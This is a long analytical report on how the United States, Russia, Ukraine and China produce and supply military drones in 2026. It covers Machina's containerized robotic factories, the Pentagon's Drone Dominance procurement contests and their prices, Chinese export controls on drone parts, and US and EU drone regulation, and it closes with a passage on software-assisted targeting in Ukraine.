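On 9 November 2026, Machina, a robotics company in Los Angeles, announced a $9 million contract to prove that its robots can build LUCAS drones at remote locations (Altman, 2026, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*). That sum would buy only 160 to 260 finished drones, so the Pentagon is paying for a trial.

Machina's robots would build only the airframe, which is the drone's body without engine, electronics or warhead. The company's task is to develop and qualify a metal airframe for a LUCAS-class drone, according to Singsit (2026), *Machina to develop airframe for US Military’s LUCAS-class drones*. SpektreWorks uses composite material for the body, but Machina chose metal because it is cheaper, easier to obtain and easier to automate, according to Geekweek's *USA będą produkować drony w ciężarówkach jeżdżących po drogach*.

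Conventional factories press sheet metal between two dies cut for one part. A new shape needs new dies, which can take months to make. Machina's system, the RoboCraftsman, holds the sheet in a frame between two robot arms that push it into shape a little at a time, following a digital design. The same arms can then trim the part, make holes, scan it for errors and heat-treat it. Staff switch from making a fuel tank to making a drone panel by loading different software.

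People still do a good deal of the work. Engineers prepare each design and the instructions for the robots. Technicians run the machines from a tablet-like screen, handle the metal and finish the parts. On one fuel tank, they welded the panels together by hand. Edward Mehr, the company's chief executive, told the trade magazine Aerospace & Defense Technology that new employees need one or two months of training.

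Machina has raised $124 million, much of it for a large factory with 50 of these systems and about 150 workers. Mehr said this is nearly as many people as a factory without robots employs today. The robots may let the same staff make more parts, and they save the months spent on dies, but the owner still needs a workforce.

The factory is also designed to be moved. A cell travels in standard shipping containers, weighs more than 50 tonnes and covers about 6 by 11 metres once assembled, Geekweek reports. Mehr told Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026) that it can start work on the day it arrives, while Aerospace & Defense Technology gives the setup time as a few days. The plan is to begin with two sites in the continental United States and later move closer to the front, for example to Kuwait. A factory this heavy suits an army with trucks, cranes and reliable electricity much better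 than an insurgent group trying to stay hidden.

According to Geekweek, each airframe takes two to five days to produce. A cell running continuously would make 73 to 182 a year, so matching Alabuga's 3,000 petrol drones a month would take roughly 200 to 500 cells. In September 2026, Machina was building five cells a year and wanted to reach 30 to 35. The estimated cost is $15,000 to $40,000 per airframe. At the upper end, the empty body alone would cost more than Inside Unmanned Systems' price for a complete LUCAS.

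So far Machina has shown much less than the contract asks for. In June 2026 it presented a small-scale drone airframe as a preview of a larger one that it was preparing for flight tests. According to Machina, the larger airframe measures about 6 by 4.5 feet and includes four metal panels, and the company finished assembling it two weeks after engineers finalized the design. Geekweek reports that the company has since tested a half-scale model at Edwards Air Force Base, quite possibly this larger airframe. Machina also placed a robot cell at an Air Force repair office, where it made a nose panel for a damaged C-17 transport plane. The work on that one panel lasted from March to May, and Machina says the plane flew again on 30 July. This is good evidence that the parts can be sound enough to fly, but Machina has not yet shown that a cell can produce full-size LUCAS airframes week after week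 at a remote base.

*Firestorm Labs builds drones aboard USS Essex without shore resupply* (Ceder, 2026) reports that service members aboard the ship have already 3D-printed 12 FPVs, which are smaller drones, in a container factory from a rival company, Firestorm Labs. The printers make frames, so the motors and chips had presumably been brought aboard beforehand. A container factory means the frame, the bulky part of a drone, doesn't have to travel as far, but the army still depends on deliveries of everything else.

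### Ownership or demand

| | Price or cost per drone | Output | Labour | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran: Shahed-136 | Guesses of $20,000–80,000; Russia's price was about $193,000 | Iran publishes no count | Iran publishes no count | Company tied to the Revolutionary Guards |
| Russia: Geran-2 | About $70,000 (Ukrainian intelligence, 2025); CSIS assumed $35,000 | Capacity above 3,000 a month at Alabuga (October 2026) | Russian workers, students from age 16, recruits from Africa | State |
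| United States: LUCAS | $35,000–55,000 | "In the dozens" early in the Iran war; mass production planned | Company employees; robots on trial for the airframe | Private: SpektreWorks, with Machina developing a metal airframe |

Private factories can also make drones in quantity, though this table alone suggests that state ownership works better. Ukraine's factories are private, like America's, and make drones by the million. A Pentagon official admitted in July 2026 that American output was still a fraction of Ukraine's, according to Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026). Russia and Ukraine get similar results with opposite kinds of owner. Both are fighting a war that uses up drones every day, and both governments pay for more.

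Wartime demand therefore explains the numbers better than ownership does, although Russia also had a head start. Alabuga began with Iranian kits and has had more than three years to grow, whereas Michael put the LUCAS stock in the dozens only eight months after the drone was unveiled. The United States also had plenty of missiles and felt less need for a cheap substitute.

The war with Iran makes the explanation testable, because the Pentagon has wanted LUCAS in bulk since March 2026. If demand is the deciding factor, American firms should be making thousands a year by 2028, much as Alabuga did in its first two years. If they have the orders and still fall short, the cause is more likely to be American factories, wages or the tightening rules on American-made parts.

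Ownership seems to affect what happens when demand falls. Rosatom's carbon-fibre plan runs to 2029, and the Russian state can carry it through even if the war ends sooner. Machina, whose investors include Toyota and Lockheed Martin, also makes car panels. In the San Fernando Valley Business Journal's *Machina Expands Its Playbook* (2026), Mehr said that defence would probably be a much smaller part of the business in five years.

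A private firm also has the right to refuse customers, which a plant like Alabuga hardly has. Mehr shows little sign of wanting to use that right. He said that Machina is "not a weapons manufacturer" but part of the supply chain, and that the morality of what it makes "lies with our customers".

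## The United States: Anduril's Ohio factory and the Pentagon's mass drone orders

Some American drone makers, unlike most Ukrainian firms, have investors who will pay for a factory before the army has placed enough orders to keep it busy. But they have lacked a customer that wants drones quickly. Since late 2025 the Pentagon has tried to become one, mainly through Drone Dominance, a programme that buys small attack drones from the firms that do best in a series of contests. So far the Pentagon has received thousands of drones, many of them late.

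### Arsenal-1

Anduril, a privately owned Californian arms company, announced in January 2025 that it would build a factory called Arsenal-1 in Pickaway County, Ohio. It promised a $1 billion, 5-million-square-foot plant and 4,000 jobs, and planned to start production in July 2026, according to Stassis (2026), in *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*.

Besides investors' money, Anduril received a $310 million grant in 2025 from JobsOhio, the state's economic development corporation, according to *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (Shillcock, 2026). The grant equals nearly a third of the plant's announced cost, or $77,500 for each promised job.

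Anduril began production in March 2026, about four months ahead of schedule, and the first aircraft left the line on 27 July. It was a YFQ-44A, a version of Anduril's Fury, a pilotless jet meant to fly alongside the Air Force's crewed fighters. Two weeks earlier, a YFQ-44A had carried out a test strike on a simulated target with an inert air-to-air missile. Air Force officials say a person still decides whether to fire.

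On 19 October Anduril said that the plant had passed 300 employees, according to J News Network's *Anduril's Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026). That is about 8% of the promised 4,000, though the company is still recruiting. Anduril advertised the plant as "hyperscale", but one finished jet is far too little evidence to judge that claim.

Even at full capacity, Arsenal-1 might provide little evidence about cheap drones. In October 2025 the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Pursues 'High-Low' Approach to Drone Procurement* put the projected price of pilotless jet fighters at tens of millions of dollars each. At $20 million, one jet would cost as much as 4,000 small attack drones at $5,000 each. Neither Anduril nor Lockheed Martin competed in the first round of Drone Dominance. The large arms companies had struggled for years to get near the price of a Ukrainian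 FPV, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*.

### A contest for orders

In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to give every squad small one-way attack drones by the end of September 2026. The Drone Dominance program followed in December, with $1 billion to spend over two years in four rounds, which the Pentagon calls "Gauntlets".

In each round, companies bring their drones to a military base and soldiers fly them. In the first round, at Fort Benning in Georgia in February and March 2026, the soldiers had just two hours of training. They attacked fixed targets up to 6.6 miles away in open country and up to 1.2 miles away in a cluttered urban setting. Officials then scored each company out of 100 on the two missions, the soldiers' opinions and an estimate of how many drones the company could make. A higher score brings a larger order. Companies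 that fail can enter again, according to the Drone Dominance Program's website.

About 25 companies entered and 11 won. Skycutter, a British company, came first with 99.3 points for a fibre-optic FPV drone from its Ukrainian partner Skyfall, which makes more than a million drones a year. The two companies had redesigned the drone without Chinese parts, which American law bars from military drones. Neros, a Californian start-up founded by two drone racers, came second with 87.5. Six of the other winners scored only 70 to 73.

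The first orders gave higher-scoring firms only a modest advantage. Skycutter, with a near-perfect score, could sell up to 2,500 drones, while the tenth-place company, with 70.1 points, got an order for 1,600. This spread the money across a young industry but left every firm with a small order. The average was about 2,000 drones, roughly a tenth of what an average Ukrainian FPV company delivered in 2025.

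The second round took place at Fort Carson in Colorado in late summer. Soldiers flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone from 19 companies, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). All 11 types in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of drones had reached 10 kilometres in the first round six months earlier. However, reaching a target area is easier than hitting a target in it.

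Perennial Autonomy, which makes the Hornet, won the long-distance contest, and Neros won the close-quarters one. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from this round's winners. It has ordered 14,000 from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial, according to Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*. Together, the two companies have more than a third of the total. A side contest for drones that drop bombs was due to begin in October. The third main round should start in spring 2027, and the programme is to end that autumn.

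### The price of a drone

The original plan was to buy about 340,000 drones for $1 billion, according to Lopez (2025), in *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. That works out at about $2,900 each:

**$1,000,000,000 ÷ 340,000 ≈ $2,941**

The average depends on a steep fall in price. The first 30,000 drones were to cost $5,000 each, or $150 million in all. The last round was to buy 150,000 at $2,300 each, or $345 million. That leaves $505 million for the 160,000 drones in between, about $3,160 each. Over the four rounds, the number of suppliers was to fall from 12 to five.

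By June 2026 officials had become less ambitious. The budget was now $1.1 billion, the target price for the last round was about $3,000, and the goal was "more than 200,000" drones by 2027, according to the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. At $5,000 each, $1 billion buys 200,000 drones, so the department could meet the new goal even if the price never fell below that. The goal may just be a cautious minimum, since the department still expects later rounds to grow to 150,000 drones.

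Neros offers the best check on real prices, because both the money and the number of drones are public for two sets of orders.

| Purchase | Money | Drones | Price per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme, as planned in December 2025 | $1 billion | About 340,000 | About $2,900 |
| First round, as planned | $150 million | 30,000 | $5,000 |
| Last round, as planned | $345 million | 150,000 | $2,300 |
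| Marine Corps order from Neros | $17 million | About 8,000 | About $2,100 |
| Neros's orders under Drone Dominance, to October 2026 | About $100 million | About 18,400 | About $5,400 |

The Marine Corps paid less per drone than the Pentagon hoped to pay at the very end of Drone Dominance, but Neros's orders under that program cost nearly twice the planned average. Neros won orders for 2,400 drones in the first round, a bonus order for 2,000 and orders for 14,000 in the second round. Terrill values all of these at $100 million, or about $5,400 per drone. The company's own announcement seems to attribute the whole sum to the second round, which would mean those drones cost about $7,100 each. Either price is hard to reconcile with the officials' statement, which Harper quotes, that the second round's drones are "cheaper" than the first's.

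The comparison is rough, because an order may include controllers, spare parts or training. The newer Archer AI is probably also a better weapon, since it has automated terminal guidance. Excluding crew costs, a $5,400 drone has to hit about two and a half times as often as a $2,100 one to cost the same per successful strike. It might well do that under heavy jamming. In Ukraine, where the simplest FPVs sell for a few hundred dollars, both would be expensive.

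### Orders and deliveries

By June, companies had shipped far fewer drones than the Pentagon said it had ordered, and the Pentagon's order figures differed. Travis Metz, who runs the programme, said that month that "we have ordered 30,000", while the programme's website listed 20,000, according to Breaking Defense's *Under 'Drone Dominance' push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026). Neros had shipped its full order of 2,400 drones by then, and the other companies had shipped 560 in total.

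The winners were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. By 25 August, more than five months after the contest, they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 then on order, or 60%, according to Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Only three of the 11 companies had finished. Three companies, including Skycutter, had delivered drones that the Pentagon had not yet formally accepted, because either inspectors had found problems or the paperwork was slow.

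Roblin attributes the delay to a shortage of parts. American law bars Chinese components from military drones, and factories elsewhere do not yet make enough motors, batteries, sensors and chips to replace them. Officials intended the orders to create this shortage and so persuade companies to build more factories.

Deliveries sped up. The companies had shipped about 3,000 drones by June and delivered more than 10,000 over the following ten weeks or so, roughly 1,000 a week. At that pace the second round's 60,000 drones would take more than a year to deliver, but the third round is due to start in the spring. Ukraine's army expected 3 million FPVs in 2025, or about 8,200 a day, so the American firms' total deliveries by late August equalled less than two days of its expected supply.

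Larger drones have also arrived in modest numbers. The 25,000 systems that the Pentagon sent to its forces in the Middle East in 2026 cost about $782 million, and nearly all were defences against drones. Just over 1,300 were one-way attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The shipments can therefore have included at most that many LUCAS drones.

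### Fifty billion dollars that Congress has not approved

For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $75 billion for drones and defences against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Of this, $54.6 billion was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a little-known office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. The office had received $225.9 million the year before.

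Only $1 billion of the group's money was in the ordinary budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bare majority in the Senate pass spending that would normally need 60 votes. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks that sum down, although she assigns it to Drone Dominance:

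| Purpose | Request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion | 32% |
| Defences against unmanned systems | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Moving supplies under attack | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Software for drones that work together | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Staff and institutional systems | $4.3 billion | 8% |
| **Total** | **$53.6 billion** | **100%** |

Less than a third of the request, $16.9 billion, would buy unmanned systems. At $5,000 each, that would pay for about 3.4 million small drones, but some of the money would presumably go to bigger machines. The Pentagon also classified the group's money as research and development funding. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the request, said that officials can buy equipment with such funds but typically do not buy large quantities of a single item.

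On 14 October 2026 Hegseth told an army conference that the Pentagon was seeking roughly $50 billion through reconciliation to build autonomous weapons in far greater numbers. He called it a one-time investment. Oliverio treats this money as separate from the $53.6 billion and notes that the budget request does not establish that the two are the same. They could still overlap, because the April request also relied on reconciliation, so a combined total of $104 billion for drones could count some of the money twice.

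Congress approved the original $1 billion for Drone Dominance in the 2025 law that President Donald Trump calls the "Big Beautiful Bill". By 19 November 2026 it had approved neither of the larger sums, and it looks unlikely to do so through reconciliation. Novelly (2026) reported in *'A terrible risk'* that Senate appropriators had already called it "a terrible risk" to depend on reconciliation for defence. After the midterm elections, McDougall (2026) judged in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option.

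The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts the whole reconciliation request at $350 billion, including $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy". Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen". A draft from Senate appropriators would move nearly $69 billion of the request into the ordinary budget and give priority to drones, munitions and the Golden Dome missile shield, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation* (2026). Drone makers may therefore get much more than they do now, but the draft keeps only about a fifth of the $350 billion, and drones would share that money with other programs.

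### Carmakers as parts suppliers

On 24 November 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon was talking to General Motors, Ford and other manufacturers about mass-producing drones. Most other accounts repeat that article. GM and Ford would sell motors, sensors and other parts to drone companies. Neither would assemble complete drones, as Chilton (2026) points out in *Uncle Sam Wants GM And Ford To Build Drones*, though some headlines suggest otherwise.

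GM is considering motors about the size of a riding lawn mower's, according to *Pentagon in Talks With GM and Ford to Mass-Produce Military Drones* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes the Journal's article. Motors that large would suit drones bigger than an FPV, so they would not relieve the shortage that delayed the first Drone Dominance orders. Officials have also met Ford and Magna International, a Canadian parts maker. Nobody has signed a deal, and profit margins are an obstacle, according to *Pentagon reportedly in talks with GM, Ford to scale US military drone* (Betz, 2026).

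The Pentagon had approached the same carmakers before. Reuters' *Pentagon approaches automakers, manufacturers to boost weapons production, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed an April Journal report about wide-ranging talks that had begun before the war with Iran. The November talks are narrower, which may be progress. Defence leaders have concluded that many small drone companies lack manufacturing experience, which carmakers have plenty of.

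### New firms with one big customer

Metz supports the programme as much for its effect on the parts industry as for the drones themselves. If the Pentagon keeps buying one simple kind of drone, suppliers have a reason to build factories for motors, batteries and cameras, and makers of other drones can use the same parts. Critics complain that the programme ignores jobs such as reconnaissance and carrying supplies. Metz replies in Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* that starting with a narrow focus concentrates demand and speeds up learning.

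The contests give Metz some support. They brought in firms that an ordinary tender might have missed, and the drones improved quickly between rounds. Two established drone makers, AeroVironment and Kratos, joined the contenders for the second round, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials*, but neither was among the 19 companies at Fort Carson. Neros is the strongest example in favor of investor funding. It raised over $121 million, invested early in mass production and was the first company to complete its order.

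Of the three firms that had finished their deliveries by late August, only Neros made the leaderboard in the second round. Griffon Aerospace and Ukrainian Defense Drones both missed it. Perennial came top of one category, although the Pentagon's tracker had not credited it with any deliveries from the first round. Perennial had inherited its order late from a related company, Napatree, and had delivered many other drones directly to military units. And a contest should reward the better drone. Even so, a supplier that has just hired workers and bought machines to fill an order on time may get nothing six months later, and investors will notice.

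Small orders make the problem worse. Neros wants its new California factory to make 100,000 drones by the end of 2026 and says the site could eventually make a million a year. At that rate, it could fill the company's Drone Dominance orders in about a week. Neros also sells to the Marine Corps, the Army and Ukraine, but those orders would have to be very large to keep the factory busy. Hegseth talks of buying "into the millions", but most of the money for that was in the reconciliation request.

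American firms could in theory fall back on civilian customers, as Machina does with car panels. The Pentagon accounted for less than 2% of American drone sales before Trump's second term, according to The Jerusalem Post. But the civilian market is little help to a company that makes only attack drones, because farmers and film crews have no use for them. The newspaper also reports that the administration may fund drone makers directly, which would keep some of them in business but make them even more dependent on the government.

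The sceptics are therefore right about the low volumes so far, but private ownership doesn't seem to be the cause, given Ukraine's output. The American companies are short of permitted parts and of orders large enough to justify making those parts. The 60,000 drones from the second round are a better test than the first 22,000, because suppliers have had longer to prepare and the leading firms have orders large enough to justify building a production line. If the money runs out first, some of these companies will own large, half-empty drone factories.

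## Chinese parts and legal limits: who can cut off the supply of drones

The motors, batteries and chips that American drone factories ran short of in 2026 are plentiful in China. American law bars Chinese-made ones from the Pentagon's drones, and China can cut off other drone makers by refusing to sell to them. Both governments tightened their rules in 2026.

### Inside a small drone

An FPV drone has few parts, and many of them come almost exclusively from China, according to Drone Industry Insights' *Global Drone Supply Chain Disrupted*. Four electric motors turn the propellers, and each contains permanent magnets made with rare-earth metals. A lithium battery powers the motors through speed controllers, which set how fast each motor spins. A camera and a transmitter send video to the pilot. The flight controller, a circuit board with a processor and motion sensors, keeps the drone steady.

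The best figures are for rare-earth magnets. China controls about 60% of rare-earth mining and 91% of refining, according to S&P Global, so ore mined elsewhere is usually refined in China. Drone makers used between 3,000 and 8,000 tonnes of these magnets in 2025, about 3% of total rare-earth demand. China could therefore stop supplying all of them and lose very little business. Because the tonnage is small, a few new magnet plants outside China might also be enough to supply the world's drone makers, provided the plants could get refined metal.

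There are few reliable figures for China's share of drone motors, cameras and batteries, and its share of finished drones is only a rough guide. China has close to 90% of the global commercial drone market, according to a Forbes report cited in Militarnyi's *USA Unable to Make Drones Without Components From China*. One Chinese company, DJI, has held more than two-thirds of the global drone market in recent years, according to New Vision's *China tightens export controls on dual-use drones* (2026). These figures count an American drone with Chinese motors as American, so China's share of the parts may be even higher.

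A few bottlenecks are in the West. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* lists infrared detectors and a type of radio amplifier that only a handful of Western plants make, and those plants need years to expand. These parts probably matter more for large surveillance drones than for FPVs.

### Skydio's batteries

Skydio, a Californian company, builds its drones in the United States and spent years finding parts suppliers outside China. By October 2024, batteries were one of the few components it still bought from China. According to DIGITIMES, all the batteries came from one supplier, a subsidiary of the Japanese company TDK in the Chinese city of Dongguan.

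On 11 October China imposed sanctions on Skydio, citing American arms support for Taiwan, and ordered the battery supplier to stop supplying the company. Skydio's customer in Taiwan was the National Fire Agency, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). Skydio asked Taiwan's leaders and the US deputy secretary of state for help while it looked for batteries elsewhere in Asia.

Skydio had a large stock of batteries but did not expect new suppliers until the following spring, so it announced that it would ration batteries to one per drone to keep delivering its X10. Its customers included Ukraine's military, according to Engadget's *China sanctions US drone maker Skydio in ongoing trade war*. A drone with only one battery has to wait on the ground while the battery charges.

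The sanctions slowed Skydio but did not stop it, largely because the company had batteries in stock and had already begun looking for other suppliers. A firm with two weeks' supply of batteries would have fared much worse. Being mostly free of Chinese parts also seems to offer little protection, since one missing component was enough to limit every sale.

China has sanctioned other American drone makers too. Shield AI said it felt no effect because it used few Chinese parts. Neros admitted that components had become harder to get, but its technology chief, Olaf Hichwa, called the sanctions a "forcing function" for getting rid of Chinese parts, according to DroneXL's *US Drone Makers Struggle to Break Free from China* (2025). A year later, Neros used no Chinese parts in its first Drone Dominance order, which it filled before its rivals filled theirs.

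### China's export controls in 2026

Sanctions target specific companies, while export controls cover a type of product, whoever buys it. China began restricting exports of some drones and parts in 2023, and since June 2026 exporters have had to give customs full details of the recipient and the purpose of the goods, according to *China Tightened Restrictions on Drone Supplies to the US*.

On 5 August China announced that it would review every export of controlled drone items to the United States case by case, and that exporters could not use simplified licences. The ministry gave national security and non-proliferation as its reasons (张, 2026, *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to US*). But the measure was part of a package responding to new American restrictions on Chinese technology, so it was also a move in a trade dispute. McNabb expects slower deliveries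 rather than immediate shortages (2026, *China Tightens Drone Export Controls, Adding New Pressure to U.S. Supply Chains*).

A wider set of rules, for exports to every country, took effect on 18 November. The notice from China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), sets technical limits above which an exporter needs a licence:

| Part | What needs a licence | Does this cover an ordinary FPV's part? |
|---|---|---|
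| Autopilot | Any model designed for drones | Probably |
| Electric motor | At least 48 volts, 3 kW and 3 kW per kilogram, and at most 3,000 turns a minute | No: lower voltage, much faster |
| Propeller | Carbon-fibre blades of roughly 65 to 76 cm or longer, depending on design, or with adjustable pitch | No: much too small |
| Radio | For controlled drones only: at least 1 watt of effective power, or control of more than 10 aircraft | Not usually |
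| Engine | Over 16 kW, or a jet with at least 400 newtons of thrust | No: an FPV has no such engine |
| Battery | Not in the notice | No |

A motor needs a licence only if it meets all four limits, which describe the motors of large multicopters. Most of a small FPV drone's parts fall below the thresholds. The autopilot is the likely exception, though that depends on whether customs officers treat a cheap flight controller as an autopilot.

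Exporters must also declare the specifications of parts that fall just below the thresholds, and customs officers who doubt a declaration can hold the goods while they check. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the ministry has promised to approve applications that meet its requirements. The rules therefore let China delay a shipment to almost anyone without amounting to an embargo.

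China's new export controls apply to Russia too, at least on paper. Some of the newly controlled engines go into the Shaheds that Russia assembles at Alabuga, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). Ukraine had given China details of the components and their makers, and its sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, thanked China for the controls but noted that they left out some critical parts. Whether the rules hurt Alabuga depends on who gets licenses from China, and after only a few weeks it is too early to tell.

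### Replacing Chinese parts

Ukraine assembled drones domestically in 2024 and 2025 but still depended on imported parts, according to the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group. Chinese flight controllers, motors and sensors are still everywhere in Ukrainian drones, according to RUSI (2025). China has also limited or closely scrutinised Ukraine's access to the permanent magnets used in motors, so making motors in Ukraine would not by itself end the dependence. Export restrictions have disrupted supplies at times, DroneLife reports, but Ukraine's drone output kept growing.

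American makers have had the most success replacing Chinese flight electronics. A 2020 ban on Pentagon purchases of drones with these parts helped build up domestic suppliers, according to War on the Rocks. Other parts are harder to replace, and even makers of drones on the Pentagon's approved list, known as Blue UAS, used Chinese sensors, motors and circuit-board assembly, according to CEPA's *Breaking Free from China's Drone Ecosystem Is Harder Than You Think*. Analysts cited there estimate that the United States would need at least five years to build enough capacity to meet military demand for one common type of lithium battery.

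Taiwan hopes to fill part of the gap. Its government approved NT$44.2 billion (about $1.4 billion) over six years for uncrewed vehicles, and Taiwanese manufacturers could win orders from Western buyers who want no Chinese components (黃, 2026, *陸無人機出口管制 18日起擴及馬達*). But Taiwanese motor makers still need the rare-earth metals that China controls.

The extra cost of a drone without Chinese parts is hard to isolate. The Marine Corps paid Neros about $2,100 per drone, four to six times the price of the simplest Ukrainian FPV. The parts explain only some of the difference, because American wages are also higher, orders are smaller and the drones are probably better.

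American tariffs now add to the price of Chinese parts, though often not by enough to change where a company buys. In August 2026 President Trump announced a 100% duty on heavy drones, thermal-imaging drones and some components, and 25% on most others, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Qualifying goods from Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the EU pay at most 15%. Leaving other duties aside, a $100 Chinese motor taxed at 25% costs the importer $125. A Taiwanese motor taxed at 15% matches that only if its price before duty is below about $109:

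**$125 ÷ 1.15 ≈ $109**

If the Chinese part is taxed at 100%, the Taiwanese one can cost up to about $174 and still compete on price, so the lower rate helps only suppliers whose prices are already close to China's. Some duties on components and smaller drones don't start until February 2027, to give American factories time to grow.

### What American civilians may buy and fly

A drone contains a radio, so its maker needs authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before selling it in the United States. In December 2025 the FCC stopped authorizing new models of foreign-made drones and critical components, saying they threaten national security. Older models stayed on sale, and owners may keep flying the drones they have.

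A legal notice from the FCC (2026) lists four exemptions to the ban. Drones on the Pentagon's approved list and drones with at least 65% American components by value are exempt until January 2028. Toys are also exempt. A foreign model can get a conditional approval, which lasts only as long as its maker keeps to a plan to move production to the United States, so the government has a continuing hold over the company.

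The main target was DJI, which accounts for most US consumer drone sales, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Expands Conditional Drone Approvals Under Covered List*. *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026) reports that DJI sued in February 2026.

In July the FCC proposed two more bans, this time on importing and selling models it had already authorized. The first would cover drones and other equipment from nine named companies, according to sUAS News' *FCC Drone Import & Marketing Ban* (2026). The second would cover foreign "military-grade" drones. The accompanying FCC fact sheet (2026) lists seven categories, including swarming drones, drones with thermal cameras or laser scanners, docking stations and anything weighing 55 pounds or more.

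*The "Military-Grade" Drone Ban* (Timm, 2026), a gun-magazine article that still describes the ban as proposed, compares this list to the features lawmakers once used to define an "assault weapon". Timm objects that search-and-rescue teams rely on thermal cameras. The list also misses the most widely used attack drone in Ukraine, a plain FPV with an ordinary camera, which has none of the seven features.

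Under separate rules on flight, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires most drones of 250 grams or more to broadcast a signal called Remote ID, except at approved flying sites. The signal gives the drone's identity, position and altitude, and the position of the pilot or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick it up, but only the authorities can match the identity to a registered owner.

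A 2018 federal law also forbids flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without the FAA's permission, even if the weapon is a lawfully owned rifle. The civil penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. Homemade bombs fall under much harsher laws, which can mean years in prison.

Under the EU rules that Germany follows, drones in the "open" category, which need no flight permit, may not drop anything, while American rules forbid only drops that endanger people or property. The German rules are looser about identification. In the open category, only factory-made drones with a class label must broadcast an identity, so a home-built drone flown away from people doesn't have to. In the United States, a home-built drone of the same weight generally needs a transmitter.

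Neither country's flight rules would stop a determined attacker, who could leave the transmitter off. The rules do let police arrest someone over an armed drone before it hurts anybody, and they give police reason to suspect any drone that isn't transmitting. A newer American law, the SAFER SKIES Act, lets state and local police act directly against drones.

### Firms and rebels in the same market

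A government can cut off a company more easily than a scattered group of buyers. Skydio had a public name, a known supplier and a product that customs officers could identify. Rebels can buy hobby drone parts through traders, as armed groups in Myanmar have done, and the manufacturer may never learn who the final customer is.

Small orders for drone parts are harder to spot than large ones. An average Ukrainian firm making 19,000 FPVs a year needs 76,000 motors a year. A group that flies 100 drones a month needs 400 motors a month, which could pass for a hobby shop's order. Controls based on size and power miss small purchases like these almost by design, because a rule strict enough to catch them would also catch model-aircraft clubs and farmers.

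Even large buyers get around restrictions. Russia gets nearly 90% of its sanctioned technology from China, up from 80% a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in The Moscow Times. In the United States, the FCC has begun proceedings against Odyssey Robot, which it accuses of falsely claiming that its products are American-made. It also suspects several companies of selling DJI products under their own brands (Moon, 2026, *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands*). The US Commerce Department loosened its drone export controls in August, partly because many of the restricted capabilities were already available worldwide.

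Evading the restrictions still takes money and time, and rebels have less of both. Skydio could draw on its stock of batteries and appeal to a deputy secretary of state. Ukraine can lobby China about individual engines. An insurgent group that loses its trader may have neither stock nor anyone to appeal to, and it cannot wait months for a new supplier.

A government fighting rebels can search parcels and arrest traders, but it usually doesn't control the factories that make drone parts. China does, and its interests may differ from those of both sides. A ruler whose drones also use Chinese parts has to stay on good terms with China to keep them flying.

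## Automated targeting in Ukraine: how many people software replaces

An army with plenty of drone parts still needs people to find targets and fly the drones. Ukraine is short of soldiers and relies on drones for most of its strikes, so it has a stronger reason than most countries to give some of this work to software. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, put the drones' share of strikes at 95% (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). By late 2026 software was steering some drones through the last part of their flight and letting a few crews control several drones at once, but people still chose nearly all the targets.

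### The work behind one strike

The table divides a drone strike into six steps. It relies mainly on Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and arms makers. Later reports fill in some of what has changed since then.

| Step | What software does | What people still do |
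|---|---|---|
| Finding | Searches drone video, sound recordings and intercepted messages for signs of the enemy | Choose where to look and check the results |
| Identifying | Marks likely vehicles, guns and soldiers on the pilot's screen | Confirm the target, which may be a decoy |
| Deciding | Very little, with a few apparent exceptions | Approve nearly all strikes |
| Flying | Follows a planned route on some drones, even without satellite signals | Plan the route and steer ordinary FPVs |
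| Hitting | Follows the chosen target to impact on drones with automated terminal guidance | Steer all other FPVs to impact |
| Assessing | Stores the records of strikes | Presumably still judge whether a strike counts |

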